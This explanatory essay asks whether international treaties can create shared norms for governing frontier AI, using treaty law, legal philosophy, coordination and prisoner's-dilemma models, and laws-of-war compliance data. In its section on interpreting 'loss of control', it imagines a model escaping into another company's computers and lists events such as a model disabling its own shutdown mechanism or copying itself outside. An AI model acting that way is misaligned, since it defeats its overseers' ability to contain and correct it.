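# Whether binding international treaties can create the shared rules of AI governance

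## Treaties, norms, and what it means for one to create the other

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds those that consent to it under international law. States have used treaties to limit the size of warships, phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer and slow the spread of nuclear weapons. Since 2023, several researchers have proposed treaties to limit frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A treaty works only when all sides read it in roughly the same way and expect one another to act on it. These proposals therefore raise an old question in international relations about whether a treaty can create that shared understanding or needs it to exist already.

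Suppose the United States and China signed a treaty capping the computation that anyone may use to train a single AI model. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a similar case, in which China and the members of NATO accept a ceiling on training. If, as Finke assumes, the parties cannot switch off one another's AI development by technical means, the main reason to comply is the harm that a violation would do to a state's reputation.

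But a violation can only damage a government's reputation with other states if they agree on what counts as a violation. They would have to decide whether a Chinese company that splits one training run between two data centres has made one run or two, and whether an American company has kept within the limit if it trains a model to just below the cap and then uses as much computation again to refine it. It is also unclear whether Washington would treat an overshoot of five per cent as cheating or as bad bookkeeping, and whether either government would restrain its own companies if it suspected that the other was not doing the same. A well-drafted treaty could settle some of these questions, but it is less clear that any treaty could settle all of them.

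### How states make a treaty

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the treaty that sets the rules for making treaties, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever it is called. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* adds that the parties must intend to create legal rights and duties, and gives the 1984 British-Chinese Joint Declaration on Hong Kong as an example of a "declaration" that is a treaty. An agreement between presidents can fall short of this definition. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a television interviewer that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, reported that no written statement from the talks included this.

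Negotiators first draft a text and adopt it. By default every state that took part has to agree, though an international conference can adopt a text by a two-thirds vote. States then sign the treaty, but if it requires ratification, a state that has signed has not yet accepted its terms. The state's only duty in the interim is to do nothing that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and it can end that duty by making clear that it will not join.

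A state consents to a treaty by ratifying it, which means formally telling the other states that it accepts the treaty as binding. The gap between signing and ratifying gives a government time to win approval at home and pass the laws it will need. A government would normally need such laws to enforce a cap on AI training, because private companies do much of the training. When ratifying, a state may also attach a reservation, which excludes or changes a provision as it applies to that state, unless the treaty forbids the reservation or the reservation would defeat the treaty's purpose.

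Even then, the treaty may not bind anyone yet. It starts to bind when it enters into force, which usually requires a set number of ratifications and sometimes ratification by particular states. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members, as ICT4Peace's *The first international treaty on AI governance* explains. A state that has consented to a treaty in force is a party. Every other state is a non-party, and the treaty creates no duties for it without its consent. Amendments also require consent, so unless the treaty provides otherwise, a party that rejects a change stays under the old wording.

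Many arms treaties also let a party withdraw if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. The required notice ranges from three months in the Biological Weapons Convention to twelve in the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. If a treaty has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention presumes that parties may not leave, unless they meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Finke compared the exit terms of major arms and environmental treaties and found none that specified when the treaty should end because it had achieved its purpose. The clauses deal almost entirely with states that want to leave early. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many parties still do not accept that its withdrawal was valid.

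### Soft law, custom and norms

Treaties are only one source of international rules, and in AI they are rare. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) counts one binding treaty among the international instruments on AI and classes the rest as soft law, meaning written international commitments without legal force, such as declarations, principles and codes. The treaty is the Council of Europe's, and according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), it puts no duty on its parties that is specific to general-purpose models. The soft law includes the G20's AI principles and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) describes as political commitments that place no legal obligation on states. Governments often choose soft law because they want to announce an aim without taking on a legal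 duty.

Custom, by contrast, has legal force even if nobody has written it down. According to the UN General Assembly's *Identification of customary international law* (2018), a custom exists when states follow a practice that is widespread, representative and consistent, and do so out of a sense of legal right or obligation. Rolling out red carpets for visiting presidents does not qualify, because governments do not think the law requires it. The practice need not have lasted for any minimum time, and a state that objects openly and persistently while the custom is forming is not bound by it. The practice has to come from states or, in some cases, from international organisations. What companies do cannot by itself create custom, which is a difficulty for AI governance because companies run so many of the laboratories.

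A norm is broader than either. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) gives the definition most political scientists start from: a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. A norm differs from other regularities in its "oughtness", meaning that people who break it meet disapproval, or at least feel that they owe an explanation. A slightly more demanding definition is useful for treaties, in which a norm is a shared rule that most of the relevant actors follow, expect others to follow and hold one another to.

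According to *What Is . . . and Isn't . . . a Norm?* (Jurkovich 2019), a norm needs a sense of "ought", a defined actor and a specific action, with the actor and action clear enough that others can identify a violator. "Advanced AI should be safe" fails this test because it specifies neither the actor nor the action. "No government allows a company on its territory to train a model above a stated amount of computation" has the right form, and would become a norm if enough governments came to share it. However, *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms* (Finnemore 2017) points out that states can agree more easily on a vague principle because it lets them leave unclear who owes what.

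Legal force does not guarantee a norm either. International law makes states responsible for their people's right to food. Yet Jurkovich argues that there is no working norm that a good state ensures its people have enough to eat, and that campaigners who try to shame governments over hunger have less influence than they would if one existed.

### Three senses of "create"

Someone who claims that a treaty created a norm may mean any of three things: that the treaty put a new rule into words, that it changed what states expect of one another, or that it changed what states do, compared with what they would have done without it.

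A treaty can create a written rule without changing what states expect of each other or how they behave. Imagine two states, Arden and Belmore, that ratify a treaty under which neither will train an AI model above a fixed size. The text is precise and legally binding. But Arden's security service has always assumed that Belmore hides its largest projects, and nothing in the treaty gives it reason to think otherwise. Belmore assumes the same of Arden. Each government therefore tells its laboratories to continue as before, in secret.

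Saudi Arabia joined the convention against discrimination towards women. Finnemore uses the case to show that putting a belief into law does not prove that states hold it.

Conduct can also differ from expectations. The United States kept land mines in South Korea in the 1990s but took pains to explain why it had to. Finnemore and Sikkink read those explanations as a sign that Washington recognised an emerging norm against mines, since otherwise it would have had nothing to justify. They therefore measure a norm separately from the behaviour it is supposed to affect.

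Conduct is the hardest of the three to credit to a treaty. *Compliance with International Agreements* (Simmons 1998), a review of the research, distinguishes compliance, meaning behaviour that matches the rule, from effectiveness, meaning an impact on the problem that the rule addresses. States can comply fully with a lax treaty that does nothing about the problem. Compliance also does not show that the treaty caused the behaviour. For example, Simmons notes that parties to the partial nuclear test ban had only very weak incentives to break it. Political scientists use "depth" for how far a treaty moves states from what they would have done without it, and compliance figures alone do not measure this.

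### The norms an AI treaty would depend on

The puzzles about the training cap involve four kinds of norm. An AI treaty would need all four, at least to some degree, for its text to have any effect.

1. **Agreements are kept.** Each side has to believe that the other treats a ratified treaty as a reason to act, even when breaking it would pay. Without that belief the cap is a press release.
2. **Shared definitions and thresholds.** Both sides have to count computation alike and agree on where one training run ends and the next begins. The understanding between Trump and Xi shows how much a short formula can leave open. Bessent's account, in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, covers any "major military operation", and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side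 had explained how the idea would work. Whether "major" takes in a large cyberattack is anyone's guess.
3. **A shared view of what conduct is unacceptable.** The parties need to see a run above the cap as a wrong and not merely as a missed target. That is difficult if they signed for different reasons. Finke lists several that states might have, from human extinction and engineered pandemics to military instability and unemployment. A government that worries mainly about jobs may shrug at a secret military run that alarms its partner.
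4. **A shared way of judging and answering breaches.** The Vienna Convention allows a party to a two-sided treaty to suspend or end it after a "material breach", which includes violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. Somebody still has to decide that this has happened. Russia suspended its part in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, while alleging that the United States had failed to comply.

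A treaty might relate differently to each of these norms. Its drafters can define a training run in an annex, but they cannot create the belief that the other side keeps its word, or at least not in the same way. So one could reasonably think that treaties create some of the norms on the list and have to rely on others that already exist.

### Makers, recorders and the ground between

Scholars who think that treaties create norms start from the premise that governments sign agreements because they cannot get what they want alone. In the version that Simmons calls rational functionalism, a treaty gives states a focal point, a single standard on which their expectations can settle when several would have worked. It also makes cheating easier to see and so more damaging to a state's reputation. Other scholars put more weight on legitimacy. In their view, officials come to feel obliged by a rule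 that a recognised process has produced, and they start to argue in its terms. On either account, a government that waits for shared practice before it negotiates may never see it develop, because the practice would have formed around the treaty's text.

The opposing camp thinks treaties mostly record what already exists, though its members disagree about what that is. Realists, who explain world politics by power and interest, think treaties record the interests of strong states. Raymond Aron held that international law can only ratify outcomes decided by force. Hedley Bull, by contrast, thought law could influence states, but only where they already formed a society with shared norms and beliefs.

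Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) give the most exact form of the argument in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They grant that states generally comply with their treaties with little enforcement, but explain this by arguing that states tend to write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. A related effect, screening, is that the states that join are the ones that would have complied in any case. Downs and colleagues allow that demanding treaties may be possible, but expect them to need the enforcement that easy ones have done without.

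Many scholars hold some form of a mixed position. Finnemore and Sikkink describe norms as having a life cycle. Campaigners persuade a first group of states, and after a tipping point, which rarely comes before about a third of all states have adopted the norm, the rest follow quickly. Writing an emerging norm into international rules usually helps it reach that point, because the text defines the norm and what violates it, and gives supporters procedures for acting together against violators. On this view a treaty strengthens a weak practice, but norms can also spread without one. Twenty states gave women the vote between 1848 and 1930, and some forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years, although no international rule required it when this faster spread began. International lawyers accept that a treaty rule may record an existing custom, complete one that is still forming, or give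 rise to a new one.

The three positions lead to different advice on the training cap. If treaties create norms, the two governments should sign early and let common practice develop under the treaty. If treaties only record norms that already exist, an early cap will either fail or be set too high to constrain any laboratory, and diplomats would do better to work on the practice first. Someone who holds the middle position would want to know how much common practice frontier AI already has, and for which of the four norms.

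## The norms every treaty takes for granted

The belief that governments keep their agreements is especially hard to create by treaty, because a treaty can bind governments only if they already have a duty to keep their agreements.

### Why a treaty cannot make itself binding

Take Arden and Belmore again, the two imaginary states that ratified a cap on AI training and then ignored it. Suppose a Belmore official asks why the cap binds her government at all. Each answer leads back to another question:

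1. The cap binds Belmore because Belmore consented to it.
2. Consent has that effect only if some rule requires states to keep the agreements they make. Lawyers call this rule *pacta sunt servanda*, Latin for "agreements must be kept".
3. Suppose the rule comes from an earlier treaty. That treaty binds Belmore only if Belmore consented to it and states must keep their agreements.
4. But this is the very rule that the earlier treaty was meant to supply, and a still earlier treaty would have the same problem.
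5. So either no treaty binds anyone, or at least one binding rule comes from outside treaties.

States have written the rule into a treaty. Article 26 of the Vienna Convention, reproduced in Trans-Lex's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969* (1969), provides that every treaty in force "is binding upon the parties to it" and that they must perform it in good faith. But Article 26 cannot be the reason treaties bind, because states had been making binding treaties for centuries before the convention entered into force in January 1980. The preamble in the United Nations text also describes pacta sunt servanda as already "universally recognized". The United States signed the convention but never ratified it, so a cap agreed with China would bind Washington under the unwritten customary rule and not under Article 26.

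The Austrian legal philosopher Hans Kelsen built a theory of law around this kind of regress. He held that a fact alone, such as somebody giving an order, can never make a norm valid. A higher norm must give that person authority. In *The Dynamic Aspect of Law*, he traces the chain behind a hanging. The hanging is an execution and not a murder because a court ordered it under a criminal law, which a legislature passed under a constitution. That constitution may have replaced an older one by lawful amendment, but eventually the chain reaches a first constitution that no earlier law authorised. To treat that first constitution as law, Kelsen argued, lawyers have to presuppose a "basic norm", which nobody enacts, that people ought to behave as the constitution prescribes.

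Mitchell's *International Law as a Coercive Order* reports that Kelsen named pacta sunt servanda (agreements must be kept) as the basic norm of international law in 1920 and 1934, but by 1945 had replaced it with the formula that states ought to behave as they have customarily behaved. In the later version, the duty to keep treaties is itself a customary rule, which makes it less secure because customs can change.

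The English legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart thought that international law did not need a basic norm. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he argued that international law is real law and binds states even without organised sanctions, but that it is "not a system but a set of rules". The rules exist because states accept them, and no master rule unites them. *The Neo-Positivist Concept of International Law* (1965) explains why he rejected both of Kelsen's formulas. Pacta sunt servanda cannot account for obligations that do not come from agreements. The formula about custom adds nothing, because it means only that states that accept certain rules ought to observe them. *International Law*, a post on the *European Journal of International Law*'s blog, EJIL: Talk!, replies that Hart missed Kelsen's point, which is that the fact that states accept a rule does not imply that they ought to obey it.

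Kelsen based the duty to keep treaties on something lawyers presuppose, and Hart based it on something states accept. Which of them was right makes little difference for an AI treaty, because neither thought a treaty could create that duty.

In the same chapter, Hart wrote that if states generally recognised treaties as binding on non-parties, such treaties would amount to legislation. A post on EJIL: Talk! describes a hypothetical version of this, in which states accept that any treaty ratified by two-thirds of them binds them all. States could come to accept that rule, but two-thirds of them could not impose it on the rest by treaty, for the same reason that Article 26 cannot be the source of its own binding force.

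### How much the regress proves

The argument is sound, but it gives sceptics about AI treaties less support than they might hope, because the general norm of keeping agreements that must exist before any treaty can bind does exist. A United Nations trade agency describes the Vienna Convention as a codification of established custom. The behaviour of governments that want to escape a treaty is probably better evidence. When Russia suspended its part in New START and when North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, neither argued that treaties do not bind, although that would have been the simplest excuse.

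A treaty can set rules on a subject that has no norms yet, and the regress does not show otherwise. Two states can draw a boundary through a stretch of sea that neither has ever used, and the line binds them from the day the treaty enters into force. They could also agree on a binding cap on AI training before anyone had a settled practice of limiting it.

However, the general norm that treaties bind gives neither side much assurance that the other will comply with a particular treaty. Arden can accept the norm and still expect Belmore to cheat on this one.

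### Fuller's criteria and the practice of legality

The international lawyers Jutta Brunnée and Stephen Toope make a stronger claim in their book *Legitimacy and Legality in International Law* (2010). They argue that formal consent to a text does not by itself create a legal obligation, by which they mean a commitment that officials have made their own. *Interactional international law* (Brunnée and Toope, 2011) sets out three other requirements. The people whom a rule addresses need some shared understanding of what they are doing and why. The rule needs certain qualities that let people reason with it. Officials must also keep applying the rule, arguing from it and defending it, which they call a "practice of legality". Without enough of this interaction, Brunnée and Toope write, written law will remain or become a "dead letter".

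The qualities come from the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who listed eight. A cap on AI training could fall short on any of them.

| Fuller's criterion | What it requires | How a training cap could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | The rule covers kinds of conduct, not individual cases | A political committee decides run by run what to allow |
| Promulgation | Those who must follow the rule can read it | The parties keep the threshold in a secret annex |
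| Non-retroactivity | The rule looks forward | The cap makes it a breach to have trained a model before the treaty existed |
| Clarity | People can tell what the rule forbids | The text bans "dangerous" runs and does not define them |
| Non-contradiction | The rules do not require and forbid the same act | One article orders full disclosure to inspectors and another forbids sharing the same data |
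| Possibility | People are able to comply | Developers must prove that a model can never cause harm |
| Constancy | The rule stays fairly stable | A panel changes the threshold every month |
| Congruence | Officials act in line with the rule | Governments ratify the cap and license runs above it |

Careful drafting can address most of the items in the table, and the general law of treaties helps. Brunnée and Toope (2018), in *International Law and the Practice of Legality*, show that nearly all the background rules in the Vienna Convention serve at least one of Fuller's criteria. For example, the requirement that treaties be in writing helps with promulgation and clarity, and the rules on amendment and termination help with constancy. Negotiators of an AI treaty would get these rules ready-made, even if they had no shared practice on AI.

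Drafters cannot write congruence into a text, because it depends on what officials do afterwards. It is also broader than compliance. Brunnée and Toope think a rule can keep its force when some states break it, as long as others work to uphold it. Their main example is the ban on torture, which in their view survived concerted attempts to weaken it after 11 September 2001. On this view, one run that broke a training cap would not show that the norm had failed. It would matter more whether other governments protested, and whether the offender denied the run, tried to justify it or showed no concern.

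A popular idea can also fail the criteria. Under the "responsibility to protect", other states should step in when a government fails to protect its people from mass atrocities. Brunnée and Toope found growing support for this idea around the world but did not think it had become law. One reason was that the 2005 UN World Summit had left the Security Council, where five permanent members hold vetoes, to decide on intervention case by case. That made the rule less clear, constant and general. An AI treaty that left every alleged breach to a political vote would have the same weakness.

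Some scholars doubt that Fuller's criteria create any commitment. Hart and another legal philosopher, Joseph Raz, saw them as conditions for law to be effective. Others, such as Andrew Guzman, attribute compliance to reputation, reciprocity and fear of retaliation. On this view, a clear rule only helps states know what to expect. This disagreement would be hard to settle with evidence because, as Howse and Teitel point out in *Beyond Compliance*, even a very well-designed statistical study cannot test for the motive behind a state's behaviour.

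Part of the dispute is about words. A conventional lawyer would call a ratified treaty that everyone ignores binding but ineffective, while Brunnée and Toope would say it has not produced law in their sense. Both sides would agree that the text has not changed what anyone expects. The more useful question for an AI treaty is whether a text can help change expectations.

### What a premature treaty does

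Brunnée and Toope think treaties can create shared rules. In their account, negotiators may write down an understanding that states already share, or extend it modestly while they bargain. Negotiators may also write a rule that no shared understanding supports, hoping that new law will form around it. Some treaties, including many environmental framework agreements, mainly set up procedures for the parties to decide on substance later. Brunnée and Toope write that concluding a treaty is often only the start of a long process of building law.

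A premature treaty is therefore risky. It works if officials begin to use the text when they plan, justify and criticise what governments do. Otherwise it goes unused and may also do some harm. Brunnée and Toope warn that a formal declaration of common values may suggest an agreement that does not exist. They also expect unrealistic demands to lead to non-compliance, which eventually unsettles the law.

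Parties to a treaty do not all have to want the same thing. The climate negotiations include governments, businesses, scientists and campaigners with competing aims. Brunnée and Toope say these participants share a working knowledge of the science, the legal and technical vocabulary and the main issues in the talks. Writing in 2011, they thought this shared knowledge had sustained the climate regime for more than twenty years. By the same reasoning, an AI treaty could survive if one party feared engineered pandemics and another feared unemployment. But Brunnée and Toope also described the climate regime's substantive rules as still unfinished after those twenty years. A training cap would have less time to develop its rules, because its central limit has to work from the beginning.

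An agreement can have effects even if its signatories ignore it. Howse and Teitel give the example of the Helsinki Accords of 1975, a political agreement rather than a treaty, in which the Soviet bloc accepted basic human rights norms. The bloc hardly complied, but dissidents organised around the broken promises, and their governments could no longer plausibly dismiss human rights as Western ideology. This fits Brunnée and Toope's account, which counts citizens and campaign groups among the people who make and maintain law. The precedent is less hopeful for AI, because the dissidents could see the breaches around them, whereas outsiders would have much less to protest about if a government trained a model in secret.

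### Interpreting "training run" and "loss of control"

Shared understandings also matter when someone has to interpret a treaty. Howse and Teitel criticise research on compliance for assuming that a rule has a stable, agreed meaning, so that scholars need only observe whether states obey it. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, an interpreter gives a treaty's words their ordinary meaning in context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose, unless the parties intended a special meaning. Brunnée and Toope note that the ordinary-meaning rule connects a treaty's terms to existing shared understandings. The rule gives an interpreter little help if no such understanding exists.

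Suppose a treaty between Arden and Belmore forbids any "training run" above a fixed number of operations but does not define the term. A Belmore company trains one model across two data centres and reports two runs, each below the limit. If Arden disputed this, Belmore would probably lose, because the cap is meant to limit the computation that goes into a model, and a company could otherwise escape any limit by renting a second building. The drafters could have removed the doubt in one line by counting all computation used for the same model, wherever the machines are.

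The case is harder if the company trains a model to just below the cap and trains it further three months later. Many engineers would call this two runs, so the ordinary meaning favours Belmore while the purpose of the cap favours Arden. Drafters could settle this in advance too, by counting every operation used to train the model since its training began. But then the company might use an old, very large model to write the training data for a new one. The drafters may not have thought to specify whether the old model's computation counts, and laboratories will keep inventing methods that nobody foresaw.

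Each definition in a treaty relies on further terms that may need defining too. If the treaty defines a training run as "the operations spent on a model", the parties still have to agree on what counts as one operation, since chips can calculate at several levels of precision, and on when a heavily modified model becomes a new one. Eventually the definitions have to rest on words that engineers and regulators in both countries already use in the same way. For counting computation, this shared vocabulary is probably large, so a good annex could prevent most disputes.

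"Loss of control" is much harder to interpret. Suppose the treaty requires a party to suspend a model after a loss of control, and a model being tested in Belmore gets into another company's computers. Its engineers could have switched it off at any time, but they didn't notice for two days. Arden's regulator thinks the engineers lost control when the model left its test environment, while Belmore's thinks they kept control because the off switch worked throughout. Both readings fit the treaty's aim of preventing AI disasters, and a dictionary definition wouldn't settle which is correct. Both governments could sincerely report that they had followed the treaty as they understood it.

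Negotiators could replace the phrase with a list of events, such as a model disabling its own shutdown mechanism or copying itself to an outside machine. Someone would still have to work out from the logs whether the model or a badly configured script caused the event. The two regulators will reliably reach the same answer only if their engineers classify incidents in the same way and trust each other's tests. Translation makes this harder, because engineers working in English and Chinese may understand "control" differently, even when a treaty's texts in the two languages are equally authoritative and have to be read together.

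Under Article 31, an interpreter also considers later practice that shows how the parties agree to read the treaty, so a common usage can develop after signature. If regulators in Arden and Belmore classified enough incidents together, "loss of control" would gradually acquire the agreed meaning it lacked at signature. Until then, each government would judge the other's models by its own standard, and one serious incident could break the treaty before a shared usage formed.

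## How a written rule changes what states expect of each other

A written rule can sometimes create a shared practice where none exists, or even reverse one. In September 1967, Sweden moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right overnight. Drivers switched without having to be persuaded that the right was better, because the law had set a date, every driver knew it, and each expected the others to switch.

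### Choosing one rule among several

The American philosopher David Lewis developed a theory of cases like this in *Convention* (1969). As Wikisum's *Lewis* summarises his definition, a regularity is a convention if everyone knows that everyone follows it, expects the others to follow it, and prefers to follow it as long as the others do. It must also solve a coordination problem, in which people gain by matching their actions and can do so in more than one way.

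Conventions can form without a written text. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) recounts David Hume's example of two men in a rowing boat who match their strokes without agreeing on anything. Rowers can feel each other's strokes and adjust within seconds, but two governments that exchange reports on AI incidents once a year would take a long time to coordinate by trial and error.

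Suppose that laboratories in the imaginary state of Arden classify AI incidents by the harm done, while those in the imaginary state of Belmore classify them by technical fault. Both countries would gain from sharing either format, because each could then check its own models for faults that the other had found. But Arden will pay to switch only if it expects Belmore to use the same format, and Belmore is waiting to see what Arden does.

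Private assurances may not be enough. Arden's minister may have learned that Belmore favours the harm-based format, but Belmore may not know that she knows. It may then still expect her to hesitate, and so hesitate itself. A public treaty removes this doubt by making the choice common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Lewis was the first to analyse this idea explicitly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*.

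The negotiators still have to pick a format, and each side would rather keep its own. The economist Thomas Schelling studied this kind of bargaining, in which both sides prefer any agreement to none, but each possible agreement could be made better for one side at the other's expense. *Insights from ‘The Strategy of Conflict’* explains his conclusion that each side mostly goes by what it expects the other to accept. Negotiators therefore tend to settle on something crude that stands out, such as equal shares or the split from an earlier, unrelated deal. For a cap on AI training, that might be a round power of ten or a number copied from an existing law, even if engineers could defend a better one.

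Simple rules are also easier to keep. In a passage that appears in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, Schelling points out that "no gas" is unambiguous, while "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and when. He did not think that the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which outlawed chemical weapons in war, explained by itself why armies did not use gas in the Second World War. It gave both sides an agreement they could keep if they chose to, under threat of retaliation in kind. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would be fairly simple in this sense, while a cap on AI training would raise questions more like those about "some gas".

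A written rule can also settle in advance what counts as a breach. In *Order within Anarchy*, the political scientist James Morrow notes that German medics in the Second World War sometimes killed their own dying men to end their suffering, which American medics did not do. He asks what American soldiers would have thought if a German medic had done this to a wounded American. They might well have seen an atrocity and retaliated, even though the medic would have thought he was treating the American as he would a German, and neither army would have meant to break the rules.

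### The hold-or-race game

A training cap is a harder case than an incident format, because a state that holds back while its rival races could lose a great deal. Suppose two states, Arden and Belmore, must each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to hold back on training larger models or race ahead. The table gives the value of each outcome to Arden, and Belmore's values mirror them.

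| | Belmore holds back | Belmore races |
|---|---|---|
| Arden holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Arden races | 3 | 2 |

Both states do best if both hold back. Let *p* be the chance, in Arden's view, that Belmore will hold back. Holding back is then worth 4*p* to Arden on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). So holding back pays if

4*p* ≥ 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *p* ≥ 2/3.

If Arden thinks there is an even chance that Belmore will hold back, holding back is worth 2 to Arden and racing is worth 2.5, so Arden races. Belmore reasons the same way, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 4, though neither wanted to cheat. If a treaty raised each side's estimate to 0.8, holding back would be worth 3.2 and racing only 2.8, so both would hold back even though their preferences had not changed.

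It is less clear that a signature would raise *p*. Even if Arden secretly plans to race, it has reason to sign and encourage Belmore to hold back, because it gets 3 if Belmore does and only 2 if Belmore races too. Belmore therefore learns little from the signature alone. It learns more from steps that would hinder a state planning to race, such as passing laws that restrain its own companies or letting inspectors into its data centres. A treaty text would most help two states that already want to hold back but doubt each other's intentions or disagree about what holding back involves.

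Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5, perhaps because a state that alone had a much stronger model would gain a lasting military advantage. Racing is then worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), and holding back could match that only if *p* were at least 2, which is impossible for a probability. Even if Arden were certain that Belmore would hold back, it would get 5 by racing and only 4 by keeping the treaty. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both states could therefore race even if they agreed on what every word of the treaty meant.

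Verification and penalties can change this. Suppose inspectors have a 0.5 chance of catching a state that races alone, and being caught lowers its payoff by 4, for example because it loses access to imported chips. The average payoff from racing alone is then 5 − 0.5 × 4 = 3, the same as in the first game, so the threshold is again 2/3.

If *q* is the chance of detection and *L* is the loss, holding back is at least as good as racing when *p* ≥ 2/(1 + *qL*). With the same loss of 4, inspectors who caught only a quarter of lone violators would bring the threshold to 1, so Arden would hold back only if it were certain that Belmore would too. If they caught 90 per cent, the threshold would fall to about 0.43. It never reaches zero, because the penalty in this game falls only on a state that races alone, so a state that expects its rival to race will still race. The parties therefore need some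 trust even with good inspectors, and a clear treaty text can help to build it.

### Which game governments think they are in

Agreeing on shared incident formats and test methods is mostly a coordination problem, since no government gains much from being the only one to count computation in its own way. A technical annex could create these norms almost on its own. Honest incident reporting is harder to secure, because a government may want to hide an embarrassing failure. Governments would be most tempted to break limits on training, at least if a lead in frontier AI is worth as much as many of them suspect.

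The value of racing alone depends on what officials expect it to lead to. An official who expects a racing laboratory to lose control of its model may value racing alone at 3 or less. Her colleague in the defence ministry, who expects the same model to give the country a decisive military lead, may value it at 5 or more. Even if they agree on every fact about present models, their payoffs could differ enough to put them in different games.

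Writers on AI governance differ in the same way. Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, thinks that many people, especially AI safety advocates, mistakenly treat the subject as a coordination problem. Ruben Brekelmans, as Dutch defence minister, described governments' choice over military AI as a "prisoner's dilemma". A post on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog calls AI a global commons problem because no single state can effectively regulate a technology that works across borders.

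The disagreement matters even if only one government is tempted. If Belmore values racing alone at 5, it will race whatever Arden does, and Arden, which values it at 3, will have to race too. Even if Belmore is not tempted, Arden will race if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that Belmore is, because *p* then falls below 2/3. Arden would have preferred to hold back. Better drafting would not remove its doubt, which is about Belmore's motives and not the meaning of the rule. Joint research might help if it convinced both governments that racing alone was dangerous.

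Another idea is to make cheating harder. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states design their AI agents to follow instructions except where doing so would breach a designated treaty. One attraction is that governments may dislike the usual alternative, close monitoring of compliance. But Belmore would still have to check that Arden's agents worked this way, so the proposal mostly changes what has to be verified.

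### Reciprocity in the laws of war

Armies are strongly tempted to break rules, and no court can stop them during a war. If treaties can shape expectations in war, they can probably do so in other hard cases. Morrow tells of an American medic by the Roer River in the Second World War who put on his Red Cross bib, stood where the Germans could see him and walked out to a wounded man. The Germans shouted that they would hold their fire, and all but one did. In the Pacific, another American medic carried a carbine and refused to have a red cross painted on his helmet because he expected Japanese soldiers to aim at it. The two medics expected very different treatment from the enemy, although the symbol meant the same thing in both places.

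Morrow argues that a treaty creates a "common conjecture", a shared expectation of how each side will behave, and that the threat of reciprocity enforces it. If one side breaks a rule, the other may too. He first tested this theory in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) and developed it in the book.

The data cover wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion in 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. Each case is one state's conduct towards one enemy on one of nine issues, such as France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War. Morrow and Hyeran Jo scored the cases from histories and press reports (Morrow 2009, *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, a draft of the book). They rated how serious the violations were, how often they happened, how clearly they broke the law, and whether commanders ordered them. Morrow then combined seriousness and frequency into four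 levels of compliance. Of 947 cases, 41 per cent showed full compliance, 32 per cent high, 21 per cent low, and 6 per cent almost none.

In a simple comparison, states that had ratified the relevant treaty behaved almost the same as states that had not. Morrow found a difference after accounting for the issue, the type of government, the balance of power and the enemy's own conduct. When both sides had ratified, each side's conduct followed the other's more closely, and he estimated that these reciprocal responses were 28 to 162 per cent stronger than in other cases. Full compliance was also modestly more likely. Democracies that had ratified behaved better whether or not their enemy had ratified, but ratification made little difference to other governments unless their enemy had ratified too.

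This fits the idea that a shared text works partly by changing how states respond to a breach. It also fits the simple model, in which a signature may not reveal much. But states chose whether to ratify, so screening may explain part of the pattern.

The evidence that clearer rules make reciprocity work better is weaker. Morrow and Jo (2006), in *Compliance with the Laws of War*, reported that treaty law strengthens reciprocity by clarifying which acts are violations. In the later draft, however, Morrow found that legal clarity strengthened responses only where the two sides had not both ratified. When both sides had ratified, 84 per cent of the cases with violations involved clear breaches of the law, compared with about half when neither had. This difference is partly to be expected, since it is hard to clearly breach a rule that neither side has accepted.

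Reciprocity was weakest when only one side had ratified, and the two sides together complied less well than when both or neither had. An AI treaty that one of the two leading powers refused to join might have the same problem.

The issue a rule covered affected compliance about as much as reciprocity between two ratifiers did. Compliance was best on chemical and biological weapons and worst on the treatment of civilians. It was also near the bottom for prisoners of war and the wounded, and higher for ceasefires and conduct at sea. Morrow's explanation is that a soldier cannot use gas unless his commanders supply it, but any soldier with a rifle can shoot a civilian or a man trying to surrender. If individuals can easily break a rule against orders, the enemy cannot tell indiscipline from policy, and retaliation may spread. The lead of chemical weapons should be discounted slightly, because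 Morrow and Jo assumed compliance when the specialist sources mentioned no violations.

By the same reasoning, states should find it easier to uphold a limit on the largest training runs than a rule about how people use AI models. The largest runs need huge data centres, so a government could not plausibly blame a violation on a careless employee. But once a model is widely available, millions of people can misuse it, and a foreign government would struggle to tell private crime from state policy.

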